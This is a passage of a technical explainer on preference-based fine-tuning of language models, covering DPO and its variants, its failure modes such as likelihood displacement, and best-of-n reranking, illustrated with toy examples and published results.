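Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones without this weight. They found that it could make the model's text degenerate. A log-probability has no lower limit, so without a weight that fades, training can keep lowering the log-probability of a rejected answer indefinitely.

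### Running DPO

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Sample two answers to each prompt from the reference model and have people mark the better one.
2. Compute the log-probability of both answers under the reference model.
3. Compute the same log-probabilities under the policy.
4. Calculate the loss, update the policy and repeat from step 3 with the next batch.

The policy generates no answers during training, which removes the slowest part of RLHF. Many developers also download an existing set of preference pairs instead of collecting their own. If the model that generated the answers in those pairs is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the starting model on the chosen answers and using the result as the reference model. This makes the answers in the dataset more typical of the reference model's output.

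Direct preference optimisation needs only two models in memory, the policy and the frozen reference model. A run with 7-billion-parameter models needs about 126 gigabytes, compared with 252 for PPO by the same estimate. Because the reference model never changes, a developer can compute its log-probabilities once, store them and unload the model.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) reports that one pass of DPO on a 2.8-billion-parameter model took 0.92 hours on four A6000 GPUs. The data were the single-turn conversations in Anthropic's public preference dataset.

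The number of preference pairs needed depends on what the model has already learned. In *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, Lin, Son and colleagues (2026) used preference data from several languages to find starting parameters that adapt quickly to a new language. With only 100 pairs in the new language, their versions of DPO and RLHF improved win rates by up to 33.4% over the standard methods.

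The value of β determines how far probabilities must move to express a preference. If 88% of people prefer C to A, the log-odds of C against A must rise by 2/β, which is 2 nats for β = 1 and 20 nats for β = 0.1. Spread over two answers of 200 tokens each, a 20-nat rise changes each token's probability by only about 5%. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries, with almost no tuning.

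Unlike RLHF, DPO never measures the KL penalty on the policy's own answers during training. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO's KL constraint holds only at the optimal solution, so the loss does not directly limit the divergence before training reaches that point. They see this as a reason DPO overfits more easily than PPO.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in 2023 on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

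The first task was to continue a film review in a positive tone from its opening two to eight tokens. GPT-2 Large, fine-tuned on reviews, generated four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, which gave six pairs per opening. A sentiment classifier labelled the pairs and also served as the gold reward. The researchers ran DPO, PPO and two simpler methods 22 times in total with different settings, and measured reward and KL divergence every 100 steps. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence. It even beat a version of PPO trained on the classifier's own scores, so a better reward signal cannot explain its advantage. Since DPO and PPO have the same objective, the gap shows that PPO, as the researchers ran it, optimised that objective less well. The labels were also unusually consistent, because the more positive review was always marked as preferred.

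"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" compared DPO with PPO on summarising Reddit posts, using human comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 project. Both methods started from a version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, that had been fine-tuned on summaries. GPT-4 compared their outputs with summaries written by people. At a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always takes the most probable token, DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO 57%. At high temperatures, PPO's performance fell to that of the base GPT-J, while DPO's declined much less. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO 26%.

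People also compared the two policies' Reddit summaries directly and preferred DPO's in 58% of 272 responses. GPT-4 preferred DPO's 54% of the time when its instructions asked for a concise summary, but only 47% when they didn't, so which method it preferred depended on the instructions. With the concise instructions, GPT-4 agreed with people on 67% of these comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other (65%).

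The dialogue task used Anthropic's public dataset and Pythia-2.8B. GPT-4 compared each model's reply with the reply annotators had chosen in the dataset. DPO did about as well as or better than picking the best of 128 samples with a reward model, and it was the only method to improve on the chosen replies without such heavy sampling. The experiment provides little evidence about PPO because the researchers tested only a publicly available PPO model and found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the untuned Pythia. They therefore treated best-of-128 as a rough substitute for PPO.

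### When DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

The derivation assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If they don't, DPO and RLHF may still produce the same policy, but one that doesn't reflect what people want. For example, when the three groups of raters form a cycle and all pairs are equally common, both methods leave the policy at the reference model.

The network must also be able to represent π*, and training must reach it. If the network can only approximate π*, the two methods may produce different approximations. RLHF minimises KL(π ‖ π*), which depends on the answers the policy itself gives, while DPO trains the policy to predict the labels in a dataset that may contain quite different answers.

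The data must cover the possible answers as well. Suppose the dataset compares only A with C. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio of C's probability to A's, which is 2.96 under π*. A policy that answers B 90% of the time and divides the rest between C and A in that ratio has the same loss as π*, but its average reward is 1.05, compared with 1.35 for π*. A reward model trained on the same pairs would have no better information about B. But RLHF also applies the KL penalty to the policy's own answers, so it would penalise this policy, which is 0.84 nats from the reference, more than π*, which is 0.32 nats away.

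Raheja and Pochhi describe a theorem that generalises this difference. Offline methods such as DPO need global coverage, meaning that the process that produced the data must have had a reasonable chance of producing each answer that any policy might favour. Online reinforcement learning needs this only for the answers that the optimal policy gives. These are conditions for a guarantee, so DPO may still do well without full coverage if training happens not to affect the answers that were never compared.

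The comparisons must also connect the answers to each other. With enough labels, comparing A with C and B with C determines all three probabilities, even if nobody compares A with B.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) claims that equivalence also requires π* to give the answer that people prefer in each pair a higher probability than the other answer. The toy example with β = 2 breaks this condition. People prefer B to A, but π* gives A 32.5% and B 32.2%, because the reference model favoured A and the penalty is strong. Yet the implicit rewards of B and A under this policy still differ by 1, as their true rewards do, so the policy both maximises the RLHF objective and minimises the DPO loss. The paper's own equations imply the same result. Breaking the condition therefore means that both methods aim for a policy that still favours the worse answer,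 not that the methods stop being equivalent. This is a useful warning for developers who start from a poor reference model, since a falling DPO loss does not show that the policy has come to favour the chosen answers.

### Ranking answers with the implicit reward

After DPO, a developer can compute the implicit reward of any answer from its log-probabilities under the policy and the reference model. The developer can use this reward to rank several candidate answers or to label new pairs for another round of DPO. During training, the developer can also use it to track how often the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one. Like a reward model's scores, implicit rewards can be compared only between answers to the same prompt. Raheja and Pochhi add that these rewards are poorly calibrated for answers to which the reference model gives very little probability.

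A separately trained reward model usually ranks new answers better than a DPO-trained model does. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model and ran DPO from the same Pythia checkpoint on the same data. A larger reward model had labelled that data and served as the gold standard. The researchers sampled between 2 and 16 new answers per prompt and used each model's scores to pick the best and worst. The separate reward model was more accurate at every number of answers. The gold standard was also a scalar reward model, which may have made it easier for another scalar model to match.

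The difference carried over to the policies. Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds of DPO on newly sampled answers, and the final win rate was 72.7% with labels from the trained reward model and 66.8% with labels from the implicit reward.

One explanation is that the implicit reward memorises more easily than a scalar reward model does. In Pythia-1.4B, a scalar head has about 2,000 parameters, while the layer that produces token probabilities has about 103 million. Zhang and colleagues assigned the training labels at random, so there was no pattern to learn. After three passes, DPO had fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and its loss on properly labelled pairs had risen. The scalar model's loss stayed close to that of random guessing on both.

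Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, attribute the problem to the implicit reward's dependence on exact wording. The implicit reward is a sum over the answer's tokens. Making one token more probable takes probability from the alternatives at that point, including synonyms, so training on one answer can lower the scores of its paraphrases. A scalar head instead computes its score from the hidden state, which largely reflects what an answer means, so raising one answer's score tends to raise the scores of its paraphrases.

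They demonstrated this with prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen answers expressed agreement and the rejected ones disagreement, with four fixed wordings of each. Both kinds of reward ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the scalar models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit rewards were about 2% accurate, far worse than guessing. This is an extreme case, since real preference data are much more varied.

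Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that the implicit reward suffers because the same model has to learn both to write good answers and to recognise them. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward picked the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, and a scalar model did so in 98.0%, yet the DPO-trained model could not write any valid routes. An implicit reward only requires valid answers to become more probable relative to the reference model, even if they remain extremely rare.

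The implicit reward's disadvantage also depends on how use differs from training. In a larger comparison, Razin and colleagues trained scalar and implicit versions of six models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on general chat data. The scalar versions were more accurate on new chat answers and on answers that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. On mathematics and code, where the subject was new, the implicit versions did as well or better.

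## Faults of the direct loss and the variants that address them

For each preference pair, the DPO loss depends on a single number, the gap

h = ln[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − ln[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)],

and equals −log σ(βh). The gap shows how far training has shifted probability towards the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. It doesn't show whether either answer has become more likely.

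### Both answers can become less likely

Suppose β = 0.1, and training lowers the log-probability of the chosen answer by 5 nats and that of the rejected answer by 15. The rejected answer has fallen by 10 nats more, so the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.313, as it would in a successful run, even though the chosen answer is now about 148 times less likely.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. When both answers lose probability, other answers gain it. This is harmless if the gain goes to paraphrases of the chosen answer, but it can also go to answers with the opposite meaning. In their simplest experiment, they trained each model on a single prompt with single-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained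 most.

This happens because of how a language model scores tokens. Its final layer holds a vector for each token, and a token's logit is the inner product of that vector with the hidden state. Training on this pair moves the hidden state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The two words have similar meanings, so their vectors have much in common, and the subtraction removes it. With made-up vectors of (−2, 0) for "No", (−2, −1) for "Never" and (2, 1) for "Yes", the difference is (0, 1). Moving the hidden state three units in that direction leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 3 and raises that of "Yes" by 3. If the three probabilities started at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, "No" falls to 0.28 and "Yes" rises to 0.71.

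With longer answers, displacement also depends on how similar the two answers' hidden states are. Razin and colleagues built a similarity score from these states and trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement.

Displacement can undo safety training. In one experiment, researchers sampled two replies to each unsafe prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and labelled refusals as better than compliance. The model already refused most of the time, so for over 70% of the prompts both replies were refusals. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, although no label favoured compliance over refusal. For Gemma-2B-IT, the rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

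Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the drop. A common alternative, adding an SFT term for the chosen answer, raised refusal rates less than this filtering did. In the example with falls of 5 and 15 nats, the term −0.1 ln π(y_w|x) would add 0.5 to the loss, while the wider gap would reduce it by only 0.38. A related method, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty only when the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model.

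DPO has often improved general chat models without such remedies, so Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often harmless in such models. It is most dangerous when many pairs contain two answers of the same kind.

### Unanimous labels have no finite optimum

The DPO loss, like a reward model's loss, has no finite optimum when all the labels for a pair agree, whatever the value of β. Many datasets have only one label per pair, so every pair in them looks unanimous.

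Identity preference optimisation (IPO) comes from the member of the ΨPO family that maximises the plain probability of winning. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data* (2024) lists its loss as

(h − 1/(2τ))²,

where τ plays the role of β. With τ = 0.1, the target is a gap of 5 nats, and going past it raises the loss again. If a share p of the labels favour y_w, the best gap is (2p − 1)/(2τ).

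| Share preferring y_w | Best gap under DPO, β = 0.1 (nats) | Best gap under IPO, τ = 0.1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 88% | 19.9 | 3.8 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | Infinite | 5.0 |

Papers scale the loss differently. Raheja and Pochhi write it as (βh − 1)², which makes the target for h 1/β instead of 1/(2β), so a value of β that works well in one paper may be wrong for another.

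IPO doesn't prevent displacement, because its loss still depends only on h. With τ = 0.1, the loss is zero if the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 5 nats and the rejected answer's falls by 10. Razin and colleagues found displacement with IPO as well.

Label smoothing also makes the optimum finite. It treats every label as wrong with a small probability ε, so the best gap for a unanimous pair is ln[(1 − ε)/ε]/β, or 22 nats when ε and β are both 0.1. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared these losses after flipping 30% of the labels in an instruction dataset. With LLaMA2-7B, the win rate was 56.8% for DPO, 57.4% for IPO and 60.5% for label smoothing. With Qwen3-4B, all three win rates were between 46% and 47%. A finite optimum therefore did little to protect either model from wrong labels.

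### Learning from single labels

DPO and IPO need two answers to the same prompt. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns from a thumbs up or down for a single answer. Its name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. For an answer with implicit reward r̂ = β ln(π/π_ref), the loss is

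λ_w [1 − σ(r̂ − z)] if the answer is good, and

λ_l [1 − σ(z − r̂)] if it is bad.

The reference point z is β times an estimate of the policy's current KL divergence from the reference model. *SimPER* (2025) lists β and the weights λ_w and λ_l as KTO's three settings. If users press thumbs down nine times as often as thumbs up, the developer can set λ_w to nine times λ_l to restore the balance.

With both weights at 1, every answer starts with a loss of 0.5. Under the toy example's optimal policy π* for β = 1, C has an implicit reward of 0.97, A has −1.03, and z is 0.32. A thumbs up for C has a loss of 0.34, and a thumbs down for A has a loss of 0.21.

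KTO's gradient is largest when r̂ is close to z and shrinks as r̂ moves away in either direction. DPO gives the most weight to the pairs the model ranks most wrongly, whereas KTO gives almost no weight to an answer whose r̂ is far on the wrong side of z. This reduces the effect of mistaken labels, but it also makes the model learn less from correct labels that are difficult to learn.

KTO scores each answer separately, so a fall in the good answer's probability raises that answer's loss. This weakens the incentive for displacement but does not remove it. With β = 0.1, z = 0 and the same falls of 5 nats for the good answer and 15 for the bad one, the good answer's loss rises from 0.50 to 0.62, but the bad answer's loss drops from 0.50 to 0.18, so the total loss still falls.

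### Removing the reference model and the SFT stage

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) removes the reference model. Its loss uses the average log-probability per token:

−log σ((β/|y_w|) ln π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) ln π(y_l|x) − γ).

Here |y| is the number of tokens in an answer, and γ is the margin by which the chosen answer should lead. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the chosen answer reaches that margin when the geometric mean of its token probabilities is 1.65 times that of the rejected answer.

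Sun (2026) explains in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* that SimPO uses average log-probability because it is closer to what determines the model's output. A model generates answers according to their probability, whereas DPO's implicit reward measures that probability relative to a reference model. A DPO-trained policy can therefore give the chosen answer the higher implicit reward and still generate the rejected one more often.

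Dividing each answer's log-probability by its length stops long answers from dominating. If every token of a 400-token answer becomes 1% more probable, the answer's log-probability rises by about 4 nats. Every token of a 50-token answer would have to become about 8% more probable to produce the same rise. DPO can therefore widen the gap between the chosen and rejected answers with very small changes per token when the chosen answer is long. After the division, the same change per token has the same effect regardless of the answer's length.

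Removing the reference model, as SimPO does, saves only about 14 of the 126 gigabytes of memory that DPO needs for 7-billion-parameter models. Storing the reference model's log-probabilities in advance would save at least as much. Without the reference model, SimPO's loss does not measure how far the policy has moved. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) reports that SimPO moved further from the SFT model than length-normalised DPO, which keeps the reference model and divides each log-ratio by the answer's length.

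*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes training with length-normalised DPO for one pass over 150,000 to 260,000 pairs. The developers set β to 5, which has the same effect when both answers have 200 tokens as β = 0.025 in ordinary DPO, where the usual value is 0.1. They tuned the learning rate and the number of pairs, because results improved up to a point that depended on the task and then got worse.

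Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) also removes the separate SFT stage. Its loss is the SFT loss on the chosen answer plus λ times

−log σ(ln[odds(y_w) / odds(y_l)]),

where the odds are p/(1 − p) and p is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. Treat each toy answer as a single token and suppose people prefer C to A. C starts with odds of 0.25 and A with odds of 1, so with λ = 0.1 the total loss is 1.77. Under the policy (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), it is 0.72. Most of that improvement comes from the SFT term, which also discourages any fall in the chosen answer's probability.

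### When the model cannot represent the best policy

DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over answers. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that when this assumption fails, DPO can make a policy worse, even with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

Their example can be reproduced with the toy answers, whose rewards are still 0, 1 and 2. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to 1, e^θ and e^(−θ). The probabilities start equal, and training can make B more likely only by making C less likely. If nearly all the pairs compare A with B, DPO with β = 1 moves θ close to 1, because people prefer B to A. B's probability rises to 0.67, C's falls to 0.09, and the average reward drops from 1.00 to 0.85. If nearly all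 the pairs compare B with C, θ moves to about −0.5 and the average reward rises to 1.20.

DPO's result therefore depends on which comparisons the developer collected. RLHF with an accurate reward model would move θ close to −1 and reach an average reward of 1.42. RLHF trains the same limited policy, but it maximises the reward of the policy's own answers instead of fitting the most common comparisons.

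Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which gives each answer in the training data an extra adjustable number. The loss adds this number to the implicit reward, so the number can account for the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express. A penalty keeps the extra numbers from fitting what the policy should learn. In the example, the extra numbers end up 1.5 higher for B and C than for A, and θ settles at −0.5 whichever comparisons are most common.

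AuxDPO also helped real models, not just the extreme case of a one-parameter policy. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The starting model scored 25.4%. DPO raised this to 27.1%, IPO to 31.7%, DPO-Positive to 32.6% and AuxDPO to 39.3%.

### Answers that the data do not cover

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak when the data cover the possible answers poorly. In one version of their example, the reference model gives a safe answer 50% of the time, a useless answer 40% of the time and two rare answers 5% of the time each. The safe answer has a reward of 0.5 and the useless one 0. One rare answer has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the model can learn only that one of the two is good, not which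 one.

If no pair contains either rare answer, nothing in the data distinguishes the good one from the bad one, and training may favour the bad one. When this happens with β = 0.2, the DPO-trained model gives the bad rare answer 53% of the time, and the average reward falls from 0.30 to 0.22. The safe answer and the useless answer, the only two in the data, both become less likely. Poor coverage is therefore another cause of likelihood displacement.

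Their remedy, χPO, adds a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which depends on the ratio π/π_ref instead of its logarithm. For a policy that always gives an answer with a reference probability of one in a million, the KL divergence is 13.8 nats, but the χ² divergence is about 500,000. The developer replaces ln(π/π_ref) in the DPO loss with π/π_ref + ln(π/π_ref) and clips very large gaps. In the example, χPO with the same β gives the bad rare answer only 15% of the time. The safe answer rises to 70%, and the average reward rises to 0.36 despite the wrong guess.

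Huang and colleagues prove that χPO can match any policy that the data cover well, even if the data do not cover every other policy. They also prove that adding an SFT term to DPO does not generally give this guarantee.

They tested χPO on summaries of Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
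| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row uses a standard setting for DPO, and the difference there is within the noise. χPO helped at bad settings, which did much less damage than with DPO.

### Three variants from 2026

Sun's method penalises the reference model's greedy answer, which the model generates by always choosing the most probable token and which DPO does not use. The penalty applies while the policy gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one. In the toy example, suppose that people prefer C to B. The starting policy gives C 20% and B 30%, so training lowers the probability of A, the reference model's most likely answer, as well as that of B. The penalty on A stops once C becomes more likely than B.

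Sun tested the method on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges each answer against one from a fixed baseline model. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method's length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers, was 46.4%, compared with 41.8% for DPO and 44.0% for SimPO. With Gemma-2-9B, it was 78.2%, compared with 66.9% for DPO and 73.1% for SimPO. Sun ranked candidate settings by their scores on the same benchmark, which probably exaggerates the gains. The penalty could also suppress good answers, since the reference model's greedy answer is sometimes fine.

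Zhu and colleagues weight each token separately to limit the damage from wrong labels. At each position, their method ranks the chosen and rejected tokens by probability among all the tokens in the batch. If the rejected token ranks far above the chosen one, the label may be wrong, so that position gets less weight. The weight is 1.5 × exp(−0.3d), where d is the rejected token's rank minus the chosen token's, with ranks running from 0 to 1. Every weight is above 1, between 1.11 and 2.02, so the method also acts like a larger β.

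With 30% of labels flipped, the method reached a win rate of 67.6% on LLaMA2-7B, compared with 56.8% for DPO and 64.8% for the best competing method. On Qwen3-4B it scored 53.6%, well above DPO's 46.3% but about the same as the best competing method's 53.8%.

As the gaps grow during training, DPO gives each pair less weight and learning slows. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by lowering β when the average of βh in a batch rises above a target and raising β when it falls below. Its length-controlled win rate was 22.7% on Llama3-8B, compared with 19.2% for DPO, and 22.1% on Qwen3-8B, compared with 17.2%. Predetermined schedules for β reached at most 20.3% on Llama3-8B, so adjusting β to the state of training seems to matter.

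### Whether the variants beat well-tuned DPO

A gain over DPO means little if the DPO run used poor settings. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained models of several sizes on a dense grid of settings. They found that results depended strongly on the learning rate and β, and concluded that developers need to tune both for each model, dataset and evaluation.

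*PORT* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning unrelated to Zhu and colleagues' method of the same name, compares losses that were each tuned separately and extensively. The rejected solutions in its training pairs contained altered digits. The table shows its GSM8K accuracies beside Qu and colleagues' length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Loss | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2, Llama3-8B | AlpacaEval 2, Qwen3-8B |
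|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.9% | 19.2% | 17.2% |
| IPO | 56.4% | 8.6% | 14.9% |
| KTO | 54.6% | 16.9% | 17.2% |
| ORPO | 55.4% | 6.4% | 9.4% |
| SimPO | Not tested | 19.7% | 16.8% |

None of the four variants beat DPO consistently. KTO's results come from paired data, so they are weak evidence of how well it learns from single labels, which is its main use. Qu and colleagues also tested five other existing methods. Only ε-DPO, which adapts β to each pair, and R-DPO, which penalises length, beat DPO on both models, by 0.3 to 2.2 points.

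*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports the broadest test, which ran 20 DPO variants five times each on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. No variant was significantly better than plain DPO, which averaged 49.8%. The paper estimates that the choice of loss changes scores by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 10 for the overall type of training and 50 for model size.

However, this test could easily have missed small gains, because DPO's score varied by about 2.3 points between runs and the many comparisons required a strict threshold for significance. If a variant's scores varied as much as DPO's, it would have needed a lead of roughly six points to count as significantly better. The result is good evidence against large gains from changing the loss, but not against gains of two or three points.

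Some variants may still be easier to tune. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* reports a grid search in which the best runs of DPO, length-normalised DPO and SimPO scored within 0.05 points of each other on average. Averaged across all the settings tried, the two length-normalised losses scored higher than plain DPO. A developer who can try only a few settings is therefore more likely to get a good model with one of those two losses.

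## Best-of-n reranking at inference time

Best-of-n does its work at inference time, when someone uses the model, and leaves the model's parameters alone. It has three steps:

1. Sample n answers to the prompt independently from the reference model.
2. Score each answer with the reward model.
3. Return the answer with the highest score.

A developer can apply best-of-n reranking to a model whose parameters they cannot access, and can switch reward models from one request to the next.

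With n = 4, the toy model returns A only if all four samples are A, which has probability 0.5⁴, or 0.0625. It returns A or B if no sample is C, which has probability 0.8⁴, or 0.410, so it returns B with probability 0.347 and C with probability 0.590. The average reward is 1.53, compared with 0.70 for a single sample. The new distribution is 0.56 nats from the reference, and the best possible policy at that distance has an average reward of 1.55, so best-of-4 is close to optimal here.

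### The win rate and the KL divergence

If no two samples tie, best-of-n beats a single fresh sample in n/(n + 1) of comparisons by the reward model's own score, or 80% for n = 4. Each comparison involves n + 1 answers, the n given to best-of-n and the fresh one. Each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the fresh sample wins 1/(n + 1) of the time.

For the second, replace each answer with its percentile u, the share of the reference model's answers that score below it. A single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. The best of n falls below u only if all n samples do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) for the best of n, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, which gives

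KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, long treated as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound, and that n/(n + 1) is an upper bound on the win rate. Real models can give the same answer twice, and the two copies tie. The derivation assigns the copies different percentiles, and merging them can only reduce the divergence.

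| n | Average reward | True KL (nats) | KL formula | True win rate | n/(n + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 64% | 67% |
| 4 | 1.53 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 77% | 80% |
| 8 | 1.83 | 1.07 | 1.20 | 86% | 89% |
| 16 | 1.97 | 1.47 | 1.84 | 89% | 94% |
| 64 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 3.17 | 90% | 98% |

In the toy example, the true divergence cannot exceed 1.61 nats, the value for a model that always answers C, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The win rate levels off at 90% because a fresh sample is also C a fifth of the time, and a tie counts as half a win.

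Both formulas are nearly exact at moderate n for long answers, which a model almost never repeats word for word, but they fail on prompts with few plausible answers. When Beirami and colleagues asked Gemma 9B for the capital of France, the KL formula already gave a value well above the true one at n = 20. Published comparisons that relied on this formula therefore overstated how far best-of-n moves from the reference model, which made best-of-n look worse against reinforcement learning than it was.

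### Slow movement and linear cost

Doubling n doubles the number of answers the model must generate, but for large n it adds only about 0.69 nats to the KL divergence from the reference model. Best-of-1,000 has a divergence of at most 5.9 nats, and reaching 20 nats would take more than a billion samples.

Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it is under the reference model. An answer that the reference model gives once in a million samples appears at most 64 times in a million under best-of-64, however highly it scores. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from a policy that earlier updates have already changed. The limit makes best-of-n cautious, but also poor at bringing out behaviour that the reference model hardly ever shows.

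Best-of-n reranking requires extra computation for every request. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it writes, so a 300-token answer from the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT takes about 10¹⁴ operations. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra answers per request. After about three million requests, the extra computation would equal that of InstructGPT's PPO run. A developer with few users may therefore use less computation by reranking than by training, while one with many users usually won't, unless the model is later trained to imitate its own best-of-n answers.

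Best-of-n reranking increases the user's wait much less than it increases computation, because the software can generate all n answers in parallel. But it can't show text as the model generates it, because it has to finish and score every answer before choosing one. Scoring an answer is faster than generating it, since the reward model can process all the answer's tokens at once, but a reward model as large as the policy still roughly doubles the amount of arithmetic.

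### WebGPT, 2021

An early OpenAI project compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning using the same reward model. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions from a Reddit forum by searching the web through text commands and quoting the pages they found. They collected about 6,000 demonstrations for SFT and 21,500 comparisons between answers, and used about 16,000 of the comparisons to train the reward models.

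People preferred the 175-billion-parameter SFT model with best-of-64 to the same model without it 68% of the time. They preferred the PPO-trained version to the SFT model 58% of the time. Applying best-of-n to the PPO model was hardly better than applying it to the SFT model. People also preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers removed the citations to make it fairer.

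Based on the reward model's scores, best-of-64 should have won about 98% of comparisons with the SFT model, but labellers preferred it in 68%. The gap comes partly from the labellers' inconsistency and partly from the reward model's errors. A high score from the model that picked the answer is therefore weak evidence of how much better people will find it.

Nakano and colleagues offered several reasons why best-of-n beat PPO. Each sample was a separate browsing session, so 64 samples gave the model many more chances to find a useful page. The reward model had learned mainly from answers by SFT and best-of-n models, which may have made it more reliable on such answers than on PPO's. PPO also needed tuning, and it made the policy's answers less varied, which left best-of-n less to choose from. The result therefore doesn't show that reranking is better in general, especially as reranking used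 far more computation per question.

"WebGPT: Browser-assisted question-answering with human feedback" examined how to divide a fixed inference budget between a larger model and more samples. It was usually worthwhile to draw a moderate number of samples. Efficient combinations included 4 samples from a 760-million-parameter model, 16 from a 13-billion-parameter model and 64 from the 175-billion-parameter model.

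### Whether best-of-n is optimal

When the reward model is imperfect, raising n too far can lower the true reward. A fourth answer, D, added to the toy example shows how. The reference model gives D once in 1,000 samples, and its true reward is 0, but the reward model scores it 3. With n = 4, best-of-n returns D 0.4% of the time. The average true reward peaks at 1.95 when n is 21. With n = 1,000, best-of-n returns D 63% of the time and the average true reward falls to 0.74, hardly better than a single sample.

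Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed this trade-off for the expected true reward. They measured the reward model's error, ε, as the square root of its average squared error on the reference model's answers. In their worst cases, every method loses some reward in proportion to ε, but best-of-n can lose an amount proportional to ε^(2/3) even with the best choice of n. Ignoring constants, best-of-n could lose 0.01 in reward instead of 0.001 when ε is 0.001. Best-of-n has this weakness because it needs more samples to find the best answers, but more samples also turn up more of the rare answers that the reward model overrates.

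Their alternative separates the two by replacing the KL penalty with the χ² penalty used in χPO. The best policy under this penalty is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β),

where r̂ is the reward model's score and λ is a cut-off that makes the probabilities sum to one. An answer's probability grows in proportion to its lead over the cut-off, whereas under the KL penalty it grows exponentially with the score. To apply the rule, the software estimates λ from a batch of samples, accepts each candidate with a probability proportional to its weight and returns the first one accepted. In the example with D, β = 0.2 gives C 99% of the time and D 1%, for an average true reward of 1.98. Drawing more samples only brings the method closer to these figures.

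Huang and colleagues fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n but chose the best β for their own χ² rule, so the comparison favours their rule. When Phi-3-Mini answered GSM8K problems and a weak 1.4-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers, best-of-n was 5.6% less accurate than a single sample, and the χ² rule was 0.9% more accurate. With the two strongest reward models, both methods improved accuracy by 12 to 13%. Many of the differences across the three benchmarks were not statistically significant.

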